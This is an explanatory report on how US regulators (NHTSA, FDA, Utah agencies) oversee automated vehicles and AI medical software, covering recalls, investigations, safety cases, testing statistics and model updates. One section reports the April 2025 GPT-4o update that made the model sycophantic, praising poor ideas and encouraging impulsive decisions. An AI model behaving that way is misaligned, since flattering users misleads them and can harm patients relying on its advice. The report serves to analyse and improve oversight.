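NHTSA used to learn about crashes of automated vehicles haphazardly, from news reports, the police or the companies themselves. In 2021 it issued the Standing General Order, which requires companies to report certain crashes soon after learning of them. The order applies to automated driving systems (ADS), which do all the driving, and to "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human supervises. By 2026 it covered 106 companies, according to *The On-Ramp* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Venable.

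NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving ADS and 787 involving Level 2 driver assistance between June 2025, when the current version took effect, and the end of that year. By July 2026, its discussions with the companies had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls.

Neither crash count measures safety, because companies don't have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive. A system with twice as many crashes as another but ten times the mileage would have one-fifth the crash rate. In June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal urged NHTSA to require this information, along with reports on events without a crash, such as traffic violations and blocked emergency vehicles (Senator Markey's office, 2026). NHTSA has said that it designed the order to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies.

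The senators also complained that only Tesla regularly withholds the details of its crashes as confidential business information. Hill and Parkinson ran into the same problem with redacted federal records in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (November 2026). Tesla's published safety statistics don't make up for the missing details. The company counts a crash against Full Self-Driving (FSD), its driver assistance system, only if the system was on within five seconds of impact, while the federal order uses 30 seconds. If a driver grabs the wheel to avoid a hazard and crashes eight seconds later, the crash is therefore in NHTSA's data but not in Tesla's count.

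### From a school bus in Atlanta to a recall

US traffic law generally requires drivers to stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around its front and along its side while children were getting off. A news report on the incident led NHTSA to open a preliminary evaluation, the first formal stage of a defect investigation, on October 17. NHTSA noted in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

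In the recall report it later had to file, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes the fault to a software release dated August 20, which changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. The software had long included features to keep the cars from getting in the way of priority vehicles such as buses. Waymo says the new predictions affected those features. As a result, the software sometimes treated a car waiting behind or beside a school bus as blocking the bus, and moved the car to clear the way.

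Engineers found the cause in October while analyzing a rise in such events. Waymo doesn't give the day, so it is unclear whether the analysis began before NHTSA opened its investigation. On October 30 an internal safety committee decided to send out a fix ahead of the next regular release, and the fix reached every affected car between November 5 and 17. Waymo's Safety Board decided on December 2 to conduct a recall, after also looking at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The recall report, filed on December 10, covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo had already repaired all of them, and because it owned them, it had no customers to notify.

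Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions. Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025). The order on crash reports would probably not have covered these incidents, because none involved a collision.

The repair was fast for the car industry, where owners may take years to bring a car to a dealer. But Waymo tested the fix itself, and NHTSA did not have to approve it before installation. The fix also covered only one kind of behavior. NHTSA's *Software May Cause Vehicle to Hit Roadway Barrier* (2025) concerned an earlier recall of 1,212 Waymo vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) followed in May 2026, because cars on faster roads might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping.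 A month later, NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) covered 3,871 vehicles. Recalls like these correct failures already found but provide no estimate of how many remain.

### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in glare and fog

NHTSA has had a harder case open since October 17, 2024, following four reported crashes of Teslas using FSD in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. Tesla has been moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone since mid-2021. Separate software is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver, but NHTSA suspects that it often fails to do so in time.

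One of the crashes, on November 28, 2023, killed someone. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on June 27, 2024, and began developing an update to the warning software the next day. By March 2026, NHTSA had identified nine crashes. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of them if the cars had been running it. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) adds that gaps in Tesla's internal data could have led to under-reporting, and that the agency did not know which cars had received the update.

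NHTSA then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million Teslas. *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026) describes this as a required step before the agency can seek a recall. A company can recall its vehicles sooner, as Waymo did.

The letter that followed on July 2, 2026, gives a good picture of how deeply NHTSA can look into a learned system once it suspects a defect. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) contains 24 numbered requests, including:

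- the miles driven each month in each driving mode
- the size of the datasets used to train and test the warning software, and how many examples show fog, glare or dust
- ten randomly chosen training examples of each condition that triggers a warning
- counts of correct warnings, false alarms and missed hazards
- Tesla's definition of "regressions", which in software usually means things that worked before a change and work worse after it
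- the reasons for a 2024 update that turned one warning from red to yellow and removed its chime

Tesla had until August 12 to reply. Failing to answer fully can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

NHTSA has the power to examine training data, but it uses that power after crashes have happened. Tesla can answer questions about training because it trained the software itself. A carmaker that distilled its driving model from NVIDIA's Alpamayo would have to refer NHTSA to NVIDIA for much of the answer, and NVIDIA might have to refer it to Alibaba for how the original model was trained.

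NHTSA's investigations can also be slow. This letter came more than 20 months after the case opened, and Tesla kept changing the software during that time. NHTSA opened another investigation, of 695,000 Teslas over unexpected braking, in 2022 and closed it in July 2026 because the agency found little demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

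In October 2025, NHTSA opened a second FSD investigation, this one into traffic violations, mostly running red lights or entering oncoming lanes. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, with 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Several of the incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested that the fault was repeatable, and Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there. Because a human is supposed to supervise FSD, NHTSA must consider both whether the software drove badly and whether the driver had enough warning to step in.

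Members of the public can also start a case. In October 2026, NHTSA opened a case, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), after one person submitted a petition with three links to videos of Tesla robotaxis. The agency will decide whether to grant or deny the petition.

### A driving test for software

On March 10, 2026, NHTSA announced that it had begun work on performance requirements for automated driving systems, which it expects to lead to one or more new safety standards. These would be the first federal standards on how these systems drive. Morrison told Bloomberg News that the agency would first ask the public and the industry to help identify "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them, and that it aimed to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

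A behavioral competency is something a driver must be able to do, such as merging, yielding to an ambulance or passing a construction zone. NHTSA has already used the idea in enforcement. In May 2026 it opened an investigation of Avride, another developer of automated vehicles, after crashes in Texas. Covington quotes the agency as saying each crash involved the system's "competence" in changing lanes, or in responding to other vehicles or to objects partly blocking the lane.

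The FDA's idea of testing a device's competency also borrows from how society examines people. Medical boards and driving examiners both test a few skills and infer the rest.

That inference relies on a lot of background knowledge about people. A teenager who can merge and park has also spent years watching traffic, so an examiner can assume that he knows what a school bus is and won't decide to pass one out of politeness. Nobody can assume this about software. Waymo's cars had driven over 100 million miles by July 2025, yet the August release introduced a mistake that few learner drivers would make. A competency test for software therefore needs to cover a much wider range of situations than a test for people, and to repeat the easy questions.

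An FDA reviewer can accept a panel of doctors' opinion that an answer was appropriate, and each maker can propose tests to suit its device. The law requires NHTSA to write one test for all makers, with a result that instruments can measure. A rule about leaving enough room for cyclists, for example, would have to give a distance in feet at a given speed. NHTSA's approach should be more predictable and harder for a company to negotiate, but it may leave out the parts of good driving that are hardest to quantify. The agency can consider those parts in a defect investigation, where it has more freedom to use judgment, so it may work out what counts as competent driving through cases like Avride's before any standard is ready.

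In June 2026, NHTSA withdrew one alternative, a voluntary oversight program called AV STEP that the Biden administration had proposed. Industry comments suggested that few companies would have joined, and safety advocates doubted that a voluntary program would be thorough enough.

### The global regulation and its safety case

On June 24, 2026, a United Nations working party on vehicle rules adopted a global technical regulation for automated driving systems. The United States voted for it, along with China, Japan and the European Union. The regulation has no legal force in the United States until NHTSA adopts it in its own rule, a step Covington calls "a lengthy and uncertain process".

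The draft that NHTSA took comments on in January included requirements for how the system drives and how it interacts with its users. It would also require the manufacturer to have a safety management system, sound testing methods, ways to monitor its cars after release, and a valid safety case.

A safety management system is the way a company organizes itself to find and control risks. It covers, for example, who can stop a release and how a complaint from a school district reaches an engineer. It would include arrangements such as the Waymo committee that approved the early fix and the Waymo board that decided on the recall.

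A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It begins with a claim such as "this software is safe enough for driverless service in Austin" and divides it into smaller ones, such as that the car stays stopped for a school bus. The company would support that smaller claim with simulations, track tests with a real bus and road records, and would have to state its assumptions, including the software version. If the company then changed how the software predicts other vehicles' behavior, a reviewer could ask which evidence still holds. If Waymo's engineers had asked that about the August release and rerun enough scenarios with school buses, they might have caught the fault before Waymo deployed the release.

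Safety cases suit learned systems because they don't require anyone to list every situation in advance. The company has to explain why its evidence is enough, and a critic can attack the weakest step. But they are awkward for NHTSA because two competent reviewers can disagree about whether a safety case is valid, which the rule on objective tests is meant to prevent. In Europe, an approval authority can make that judgment before sale. NHTSA could more easily require a company to have a safety case, keep it current and hand it over on request. This requirement would be easy to check, but a company could satisfy it with a poor argument. Venable reports that NHTSA plans to address safety cases and safety management systems in guidance, which would not bind companies.

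### What 275 million miles would show

Another way to judge a driving system is to count deaths, without examining how it works. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far a fleet would have to drive for this method to work, using the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

The calculation is the same as the one for the number of error-free test cases a medical device needs, with miles in place of cases. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate, *m* miles without a death give a 95% upper bound of about 3/*m* deaths per mile. To lower that bound to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet needs to drive *m* ≈ 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death.

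That assumes no deaths. With one death, the fleet would need about 435 million miles, and with two, about 578 million. Showing that a system is better than human drivers takes far more miles if the difference is modest. If the system's true death rate were 20% lower, a company would need roughly five or six billion miles for an even chance of proving any improvement.

At the two million miles a week that Waymo was driving in October 2025, 275 million miles would take about two years and eight months, or less if its fleet grows. Tesla said in a post on X, which NHTSA quoted back to the company, that its global fleet drives half a million miles every three and a half minutes. At that rate, the fleet would cover 275 million miles in about 32 hours. But a human was driving for many of those miles, and on the rest a human was supposed to be ready to take over. A low death rate for supervised driving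 is therefore evidence about the driver and the software together, and can't show how the software would perform alone.

The national rate is also an unfair comparison because it includes old cars, rural highways and drunk drivers. A new robotaxi on slow city streets should easily do better. The senators likewise criticized Tesla for comparing its cars with a much older national fleet. They added that Tesla counted only its own crashes in which airbags deployed but compared them with all US crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, a much broader group.

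Software updates are the biggest problem for the calculation, because it assumes a constant death rate and each update can change that rate. Waymo released the replacement for its faulty software eleven weeks after the faulty version. Even if every Waymo mile in that time had been driven on the faulty version, the total would be about 22 million miles. Zero deaths over that distance would show only that the death rate was below about 14 per 100 million miles, more than twelve times the human benchmark. No company can wait 275 million miles between releases, especially when the next one contains a safety fix.

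After an update, engineers reuse old evidence by replaying recorded situations with the new software and studying the cases where it behaves differently. This works well if they can tell which behavior a change might affect. In Waymo's case, a change in prediction altered how the cars treated school buses, and Waymo deployed it anyway. Injuries and minor crashes are also much more common than deaths, so a fleet can collect useful evidence about them during a single release. A system with few minor crashes is probably less likely to kill someone, but it could still have a rare, lethal fault that minor crashes don't reveal.

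### Should manufacturers certify themselves?

The best argument for self-certification is speed. The FDA's review of UpDoc was quick, and it still took 85 days. If Waymo's school-bus fix had needed a review of that length, the company could not have installed it until late January 2026. Until then, it would have had to withdraw the cars or go back to older software. Approval would also require a test for driving, which NHTSA doesn't have. Without an agreed test, a reviewer would mostly be reading the company's own arguments, and federal approval might make the public more confident than the evidence justified. Under self-certification, the manufacturer remains clearly responsible, and NHTSA can still demand its records, order a recall and impose penalties.

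The argument against this approach is that other people on the road help discover faults without having agreed to it. NHTSA learned of the school-bus problem from the news, weeks after Waymo had deployed the software widely. In the FSD case, someone had died in a crash before the investigation began. Certification also provides little assurance where no standard exists. When a company certifies a robotaxi today, it declares that the brakes can stop the car but makes no legal promise that the software will apply them.

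This last objection is the most serious, but it applies more to the missing standard than to self-certification. If NHTSA had a good driving standard, manufacturers could certify to it, and the agency could buy or borrow cars and check them, as it does with brakes. Approval before sale would not have prevented the school-bus fault by itself, because the August release would have replaced an approved July version. To catch the fault, NHTSA would have had to review every release, using a test in which the software happened to classify the car as being in the way.

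Better information after release would help under either system and is much easier to achieve. If companies had to report mileage and fleet size, NHTSA could calculate crash rates and see whether they rise after an update. Requiring them to report serious traffic violations would let the agency learn that cars were passing school buses without depending on a bystander's video. NHTSA is already writing a rule to make the crash-reporting order permanent, and it could add both requirements to that rule.

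## What happens when the model changes after release

Test results describe one version of a product under particular conditions, and both the product and the conditions can change after release. Sometimes the maker changes the product, as Waymo did with its August 2025 software. The maker knows about such a change in advance, so it can test the new version first.

In other cases, the developer of the general-purpose model updates or retires it. The product maker may get a few months' notice, or it may learn of the change when a customer reports unexpected behavior.

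Performance can also drift when the model stays the same but its users or conditions change. If a hospital starts sending surgical patients home two days earlier, its discharge assistant will serve sicker people than the ones in its tests, and advice that used to be safe may no longer be cautious enough. A driving model's performance can drift in the same way when a city installs a kind of traffic signal that is missing from the training data. RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* reported that the FDA has asked for advice on detecting changes in a device's inputs and outputs. The agency's quality rules offer little help because, as Lenz points out, they require new verification when a maker changes the design, and drift can occur without any design change.

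### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

The maker of a cleared device normally needs a new 510(k) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If the FDA authorizes a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) together with the device, the maker can make the changes listed in the plan without another submission. Such plans appeared as early as 2020, according to Covington, and Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for them in December 2022.

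The U.S. Code allows a plan to cover "planned changes" only if the device is safe and effective without them. A company therefore can't use a plan to sell an unfinished device and promise to fix it later. A device with 510(k) clearance must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate after the changes. A competitor that uses the device as a predicate must compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, before any changes under the plan. Otherwise, changes the FDA never saw in finished form could become the baseline for the next product.

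The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance and replaced the 2024 edition of the same title. Both editions divide a plan into three parts.

The plan starts with a description of modifications, which the FDA recommends limiting to a small number of specific changes that the maker can verify and validate. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether updates will install automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version. Suitable changes include retraining to improve accuracy and accepting images from a new model of scanner. All changes must stay within the device's intended use. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the agency's example of a tool that analyzes skin lesions. Under a plan, its maker could extend the tool to more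 smartphones if their cameras met minimum specifications, but could not add thermal imaging or offer the tool to patients.

Next comes the modification protocol, which explains how the maker will develop, test and install each change. It covers four subjects:

- how the maker will collect new data and keep the test cases separate from the training data
- which parts of the model may change, and what will trigger retraining
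- how the maker will test the new version, with pass marks set in advance
- how the maker will install the update, inform users, monitor the results and, if necessary, go back to the previous version

The FDA wants the maker to compare each new version with both the original device and the latest modified one. If a plan compared each update only with the previous version and allowed it to be one percentage point less accurate, five updates could all pass and leave the device five points less accurate than the one the FDA reviewed. If a new version fails its tests and the maker cannot resolve the failure, the maker must record the failure and leave the change out.

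In the impact assessment, the maker then weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others. For example, a more sensitive model and a cheaper camera might each be acceptable but together produce too many false alarms. The maker also has to explain how the tests in the protocol will control these risks.

A maker that departs from its authorized plan will probably need a new submission, and the FDA can treat the device as adulterated and misbranded, which is grounds for seizure or an injunction.

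Few companies use these plans so far. Innolitics' *2025 Year in Review* found them in 30 of 295 AI device clearances in 2025, or 10%. Its *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) found that 12 of 86 authorizations that quarter referred to one. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reported that Patryk Dabek and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis called the low use a "missed opportunity".

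One reason may be that companies have another fairly quick route. A maker changing its own device can sometimes file a Special 510(k), which the FDA decided in a median of 29 days that quarter, compared with 170.5 days for a traditional submission. Lunit changed its mammography model and the model's outputs this way. A company that updates its model once a year may prefer to wait a month rather than write a plan that anticipates every detail.

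### Software updates in cars

A carmaker can update the software in cars it has already sold, including wirelessly, without NHTSA's permission. Federal law forbids a manufacturer from knowingly disabling equipment that a safety standard requires, but it does not prohibit an update that only changes how the car drives.

NHTSA wrote to Tesla in October 2021 that a manufacturer must file a recall notice if an over-the-air update mitigates a defect that poses an unreasonable safety risk. Tesla had sent out an update in September that helped its Autopilot driver assistance system recognize the flashing lights of emergency vehicles, but it did not file a recall. NHTSA had opened an investigation in August into Teslas hitting parked emergency vehicles.

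A recall creates a public record of the defect, and NHTSA can later examine whether the repair worked. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add stronger driver warnings to Autopilot through a software update. Four months later, after more crashes, NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the update was adequate.

An update can also introduce a defect. In October 2021, Tesla released a new version of its Full Self-Driving test software, and within hours some drivers were getting false collision warnings and unexpected braking. Tesla limited the damage by returning cars to earlier software and sending out a corrected version within about two days. It also filed a recall covering 11,704 vehicles.

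Many other countries regulate how a carmaker manages its updates. UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, applies in the European Union and Japan, among others, but not in the United States. A manufacturer needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its software update management system. Under that system, the manufacturer must record the software in each type of vehicle, identify which vehicles an update is for, and assess whether the update affects anything an approval authority has already approved. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the authority before releasing the update. An identification number in the vehicle lets inspectors check that the approved software is installed.

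The regulation also requires a car to return to its previous software or enter a safe state if an over-the-air installation fails. This requirement does not cover an update that installs correctly but makes the car drive badly. A hosted model behind a voice assistant is even further from the regulation's main focus, because its developer can change it without installing anything in the car.

### Exemptions that change with the driving system

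The FDA's plans require a maker to describe future changes in advance. NHTSA decided not to try this for robotaxis that need an exemption, such as Zoox's. In the past, the agency set any conditions on an exemption once, for the life of the vehicles. In its July 2026 notice, NHTSA said this is often impractical for automated driving systems, which may start with slow trips in a small area and later gain entirely different capabilities.

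Under the new approach, the exemption contains a permanent condition that the vehicles remain subject to NHTSA's oversight. A separate document, called an operational authorization, sets the detailed operating terms. NHTSA issues the first authorization together with the exemption, so the manufacturer can begin service immediately. NHTSA can then change the terms as the system develops or safety problems appear.

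This allows NHTSA to judge a system by what it can do now. The agency based the approach on its program for research and demonstration vehicles, under which it exempted more than 460 imported vehicles from 2016 through 2025. That experience is useful, but commercial fleets can be much larger. NHTSA must take public comments on the original application, but its description of later authorizations includes no such step.

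The authorizations cover how the vehicles operate, so it is unclear whether a manufacturer would need a new one for a major software release if the cars kept to the same streets and speeds. NHTSA also lacks this control over robotaxis that need no exemption.

### When the developer changes the model

A PCCP works poorly for a change that the product maker does not control. If the company behind the discharge assistant wants a plan for the next version of the hosted model it uses, it can't describe the modification, because the model's developer may not have decided what to change. The company can promise to test the finished assistant and reject any version that fails, but that helps little if the developer is about to switch off the old version.

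By law, a device with a plan for future changes must be safe and effective without them, but an assistant left unchanged stops working once the developer retires its model. The FDA's regulation on new 510(k) submissions applies to a device that is "about to be" significantly changed, so it depends on the company knowing about the change in advance. A company that learns of a change to its hosted model only afterward is already selling the changed device.

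According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper distinguishes changes that the device maker starts, the continuing evolution of a model, and updates by an outside developer. The possible controls range from a record in the device maker's own quality system to FDA authorization before the change takes effect. Advance authorization would work only if the outside developer kept the old version running during the review, which would take nearly six months at the recent median for traditional 510(k)s.

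Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible ways to detect and respond to outside updates. Hall Render describes how the maker could use the test results from before sale as a baseline and rerun the same tests after a change. The law firm Wilson Sonsini adds that the maker could run the tests on a schedule as well as after events such as a change to the underlying model. Scheduled tests are important because they could catch changes the maker hasn't heard about.

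The FDA could approve a fixed set of tests in a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) and allow any new version of the model that passes them. A consultant at Innolitics described a PCCP to the agency's advisers as "test-driven development, but you're getting your tests pre-approved." There is some support for this idea in the FDA guidance, under which more comprehensive testing may justify a broader set of changes. But the FDA also asks developers to specify the modifications, and the tests would have to cover whatever the developer changed.

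### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, shows how difficult that can be. The company released an update on April 24 and 25, 2025. Users soon noticed that the model had become much more sycophantic, praising poor ideas and encouraging angry or impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on April 27 to reduce the problem. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

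OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, together with other changes, had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. The new version did well in automated tests, and people in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the new version.

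A medical product using a fixed, dated version of GPT-4o would have been unaffected. The maker of a product that always used the same version as ChatGPT would have had a few days, over a weekend, to notice that the assistant now agreed too readily with patients who wanted to stay home. A monthly test would probably have missed the episode. A nightly test using medical exam questions might have missed it too, because sycophancy may not show up on an exam.

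### Models retire before cars do

Developers eventually retire even the dated versions of their models. Anthropic's policy in 2025 was to give customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. That year it gave them about ten weeks to stop using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first released in June 2024. OpenAI announced in April 2025 that it would remove GPT-4.5 from its service for software developers three months later. GPT-4.5 was a preview that had been available for less than two months, so a careful device maker would not have built on it. Still, the notice period shows how quickly developers expect their customers to move. A government order can also make a model unavailable without notice.

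Cars and medical equipment last much longer than a model version stays available. The average car on US roads was 12.8 years old in 2025, according to S&P Global Mobility, and a hospital may use a CT scanner for about ten years. If each model version were available for 18 months, a product used for 12 years would need eight versions. Its maker would have to validate the product again for each of the seven replacements, perhaps long after it had stopped selling the product.

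This problem mainly affects hosted models. A driving model normally runs on a computer inside the car, so it keeps working after its developer stops working on it. But a carmaker that distilled its driving model from a larger model may later need the larger one to train a corrected version, so it would be wise to keep a copy.

### How many cases would reveal a change

Even a company that knows about an update may need a very large test to tell whether the new version is more dangerous. Suppose the discharge assistant makes a serious error in 0.1% of conversations, and a new model version raises the rate to 0.3%. The company tests both versions and wants an 80% chance of detecting the increase, which statisticians call 80% power. It also accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference when there is none. The usual formula for the number of test cases per version is:

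*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is the old error rate and *p*₂ is the new one. The 1.96 comes from the 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With *p*₁ = 0.001 and *p*₂ = 0.003, each version must be tested on about 7,800 cases. In that many cases, the old version would make about 8 serious errors and the new one about 23. In 1,000 cases, the expected numbers would be 1 and 3, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

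| Old error rate | New error rate | Test cases per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | about 770 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | about 7,800 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 23,500 |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | about 78,000 |

A clinician would need 650 hours to grade 7,800 conversations at five minutes each. The company can save some work by running the same cases through both versions. About 4,000 cases would be enough if the new version repeated every error of the old one and added others, but that is the best possible outcome, and a model that answers the same question differently each time will not come close to it. The company would also need the old version's answers, so it should save them before the developer retires the model.

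Real conversations accumulate too slowly to reach 7,800 during a 60-day notice period. If the assistant handles 2,000 a month, the company could run the new version on only about 4,000 in that time, without showing patients the answers.

The consultant at Innolitics has proposed running a performance test every night to catch a hosted model that changes without notice. This would work well for obvious changes, such as a new answer format or a sudden refusal to discuss drug doses. It would take much longer to catch rare errors, because a nightly test of 300 new cases would need 26 nights to reach 7,800, and repeating the same 300 cases would add little. Checking for a significant difference every night also multiplies false alarms, so the company would need a stricter threshold, which would require even more cases.

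### What a product maker can do

Using a dated version of the model is the easiest precaution, and any medical product on a hosted model should probably take it. It prevents most surprises like those with GPT-4o, but other things that affect the answers can still change. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that three faults in its serving infrastructure had made some of Claude's answers worse in the previous weeks. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply. Anthropic had not released a new version, so a company checking only the version name would have missed the problem.

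Repeated benchmarking can catch such faults if they are common. It can also detect some drift if the maker keeps adding recent cases, because a fixed set of test questions will give the same score even if the patients have changed. For rare errors, the calculation above suggests concentrating tests on the most dangerous situations, which the maker has to identify beforehand. If chest pain comes up in 2% of conversations but accounts for most serious errors, a test made up only of chest pain cases can detect the same deterioration with far fewer cases than a test drawn from all conversations.

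The best response to a bad update is to roll back to the previous version, as long as that version is still available. For a hosted model, the developer controls whether it is. A product maker can ask in its contract for the old version to stay available for several months after each update, which would also give the maker time to test the new one. However, the old version may contain a fault that the update fixed. A carmaker may then have to choose between two known hazards, or disable the feature until it has a version without either.

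A local copy of the weights gives the product maker the most control. The maker can rerun old tests at any time and can make later changes under a PCCP, because it decides when the model changes. However, it has to run and secure the model itself, and it may have to use a weaker one, since developers do not release the weights of many of their strongest models. A frozen model also lacks information about drugs or treatment guidelines that appear after its training. Retrieval can supply newer guidelines, but the maker then has to treat changes to those documents as changes to the device.

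For a function whose failure could kill someone, such as advice on chest pain, the extra control is probably worth a somewhat weaker model. If the maker needs a model that only the developer can run, it could negotiate for the developer to keep one version available throughout the device's service life, or to leave a copy of the weights with a third party that would release them if the service ended. Buyers of conventional software have used this second arrangement, called escrow, for decades. A small device company would still need the computers and engineers to run the model.

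## Where the authority of US regulators overlaps or stops

The FDA and NHTSA regulate products, but a product built on a general-purpose model may do work that another authority regulates. Software that renews prescriptions does something states reserve for licensed practitioners, and a robotaxi replaces a licensed driver. Other federal agencies oversee medical records, advertising and the export of the models.

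| Authority | Main legal basis | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | The sale of medical devices and drugs |
| State medical licensing agencies | State medical practice acts | Who may diagnose, treat and prescribe |
| Federal health IT office | HITECH Act of 2009 and 21st Century Cures Act | Certified medical record software |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | FTC Act | Deceptive or unfair business practices |
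| NHTSA | National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act | Vehicle design and performance |
| State vehicle agencies | State vehicle codes | Driver licenses, traffic rules and operating permits |
| Commerce Department | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Foreign access to sensitive technology |

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Federal device law partly leaves the practice of medicine to the states. Under 21 U.S.C. 396, the FDA may not interfere when a practitioner prescribes or uses a legally marketed device for a patient. This rule protects a doctor's choice of tools but does not exempt a company that sells software to do the doctor's job.

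Doctronic, an AI chatbot service, renews existing prescriptions for Utah residents. The chatbot asks about the patient's medical history and checks a national pharmacy database, then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or transfers the patient to a doctor (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*).

A Utah program lets the state suspend particular rules while it tests an AI product. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025 for 12 months, commits the state's licensing division not to enforce the ban on unlicensed practice against Doctronic for approved prescription renewals. The division also agreed not to discipline a doctor who is only the named prescriber and relies on the AI without dealing with the patient. The state did not waive federal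 law, and Doctronic must obtain any federal permission it needs.

The FDA has a strong claim to oversee this software. Doctronic's chatbot deals with patients, so it falls outside the exclusion for decision support, which covers only tools for health care professionals. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, concluded that the service meets the definition of a device under the FDA's own guidance. Doctronic's executives consider the service part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and would not tell Perrone whether they had asked the FDA for permission. But the device definition has no exemption for software whose work a state treats as medicine, so the same service can be both.

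Drug law is a separate problem. Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* notes that federal misbranding law requires a licensed practitioner to do the prescribing. Doctronic might argue that the named doctor is the prescriber, but that argument would be weak if the doctor never saw the renewal. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let an AI system count as a practitioner if a state authorized it to prescribe and the FDA authorized it as a device, so Utah's permission alone would not be enough.

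The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) also objected. It wrote on April 20 that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and it recommended immediate suspension. Eleven of its 14 members signed. The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), noting that the board's role is advisory. It added that in the current phase a physician approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. In the next phase physicians would review renewals soon afterward, and later they would check only a random sample.

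The University of Illinois College of Law's *Is Utah's first-in-the-nation pilot program allowing AI to renew prescriptions legal* reports that the initial review covers 250 cases. If physicians found no serious errors in 250 independent cases, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. Doctronic's earlier evidence came from its own scientists, who studied 500 telehealth visits and found that the AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of them. That study measured diagnosis, but a renewal depends more on whether the patient's condition has changed.

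In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether Doctronic should have to see a patient's full medical record. A pharmacy database shows which prescriptions a patient has filled, but not recent kidney tests or a doctor's note about stopping a drug. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free telehealth visit. The office argued that pharmacists and telehealth companies already renew prescriptions on limited information, and that a strict rule would shut out people without a regular doctor. But it conceded that missing information matters most in chronic illness, which is what Doctronic treats.

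The office also proposed removing a drug for irregular heartbeats from the list of about 190 medicines and requiring questions about bleeding before each renewal of certain drugs that prevent clots. It wanted Doctronic to delete a disclaimer of malpractice liability and to exempt renewals from a cap on damages of $200 or six months of fees, whichever is greater. These conditions resemble the special controls that the FDA sets for a new type of device, but the FDA would normally examine performance data before patients used the device.

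No one with authority over devices has yet publicly reviewed Doctronic's software, and the board with authority in medicine can only advise. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, quotes a prediction in a *New England Journal of Medicine* article that "nothing will happen" unless the FDA acts against Doctronic. Perrone reports that the agency has indicated it will take a hands-off approach.

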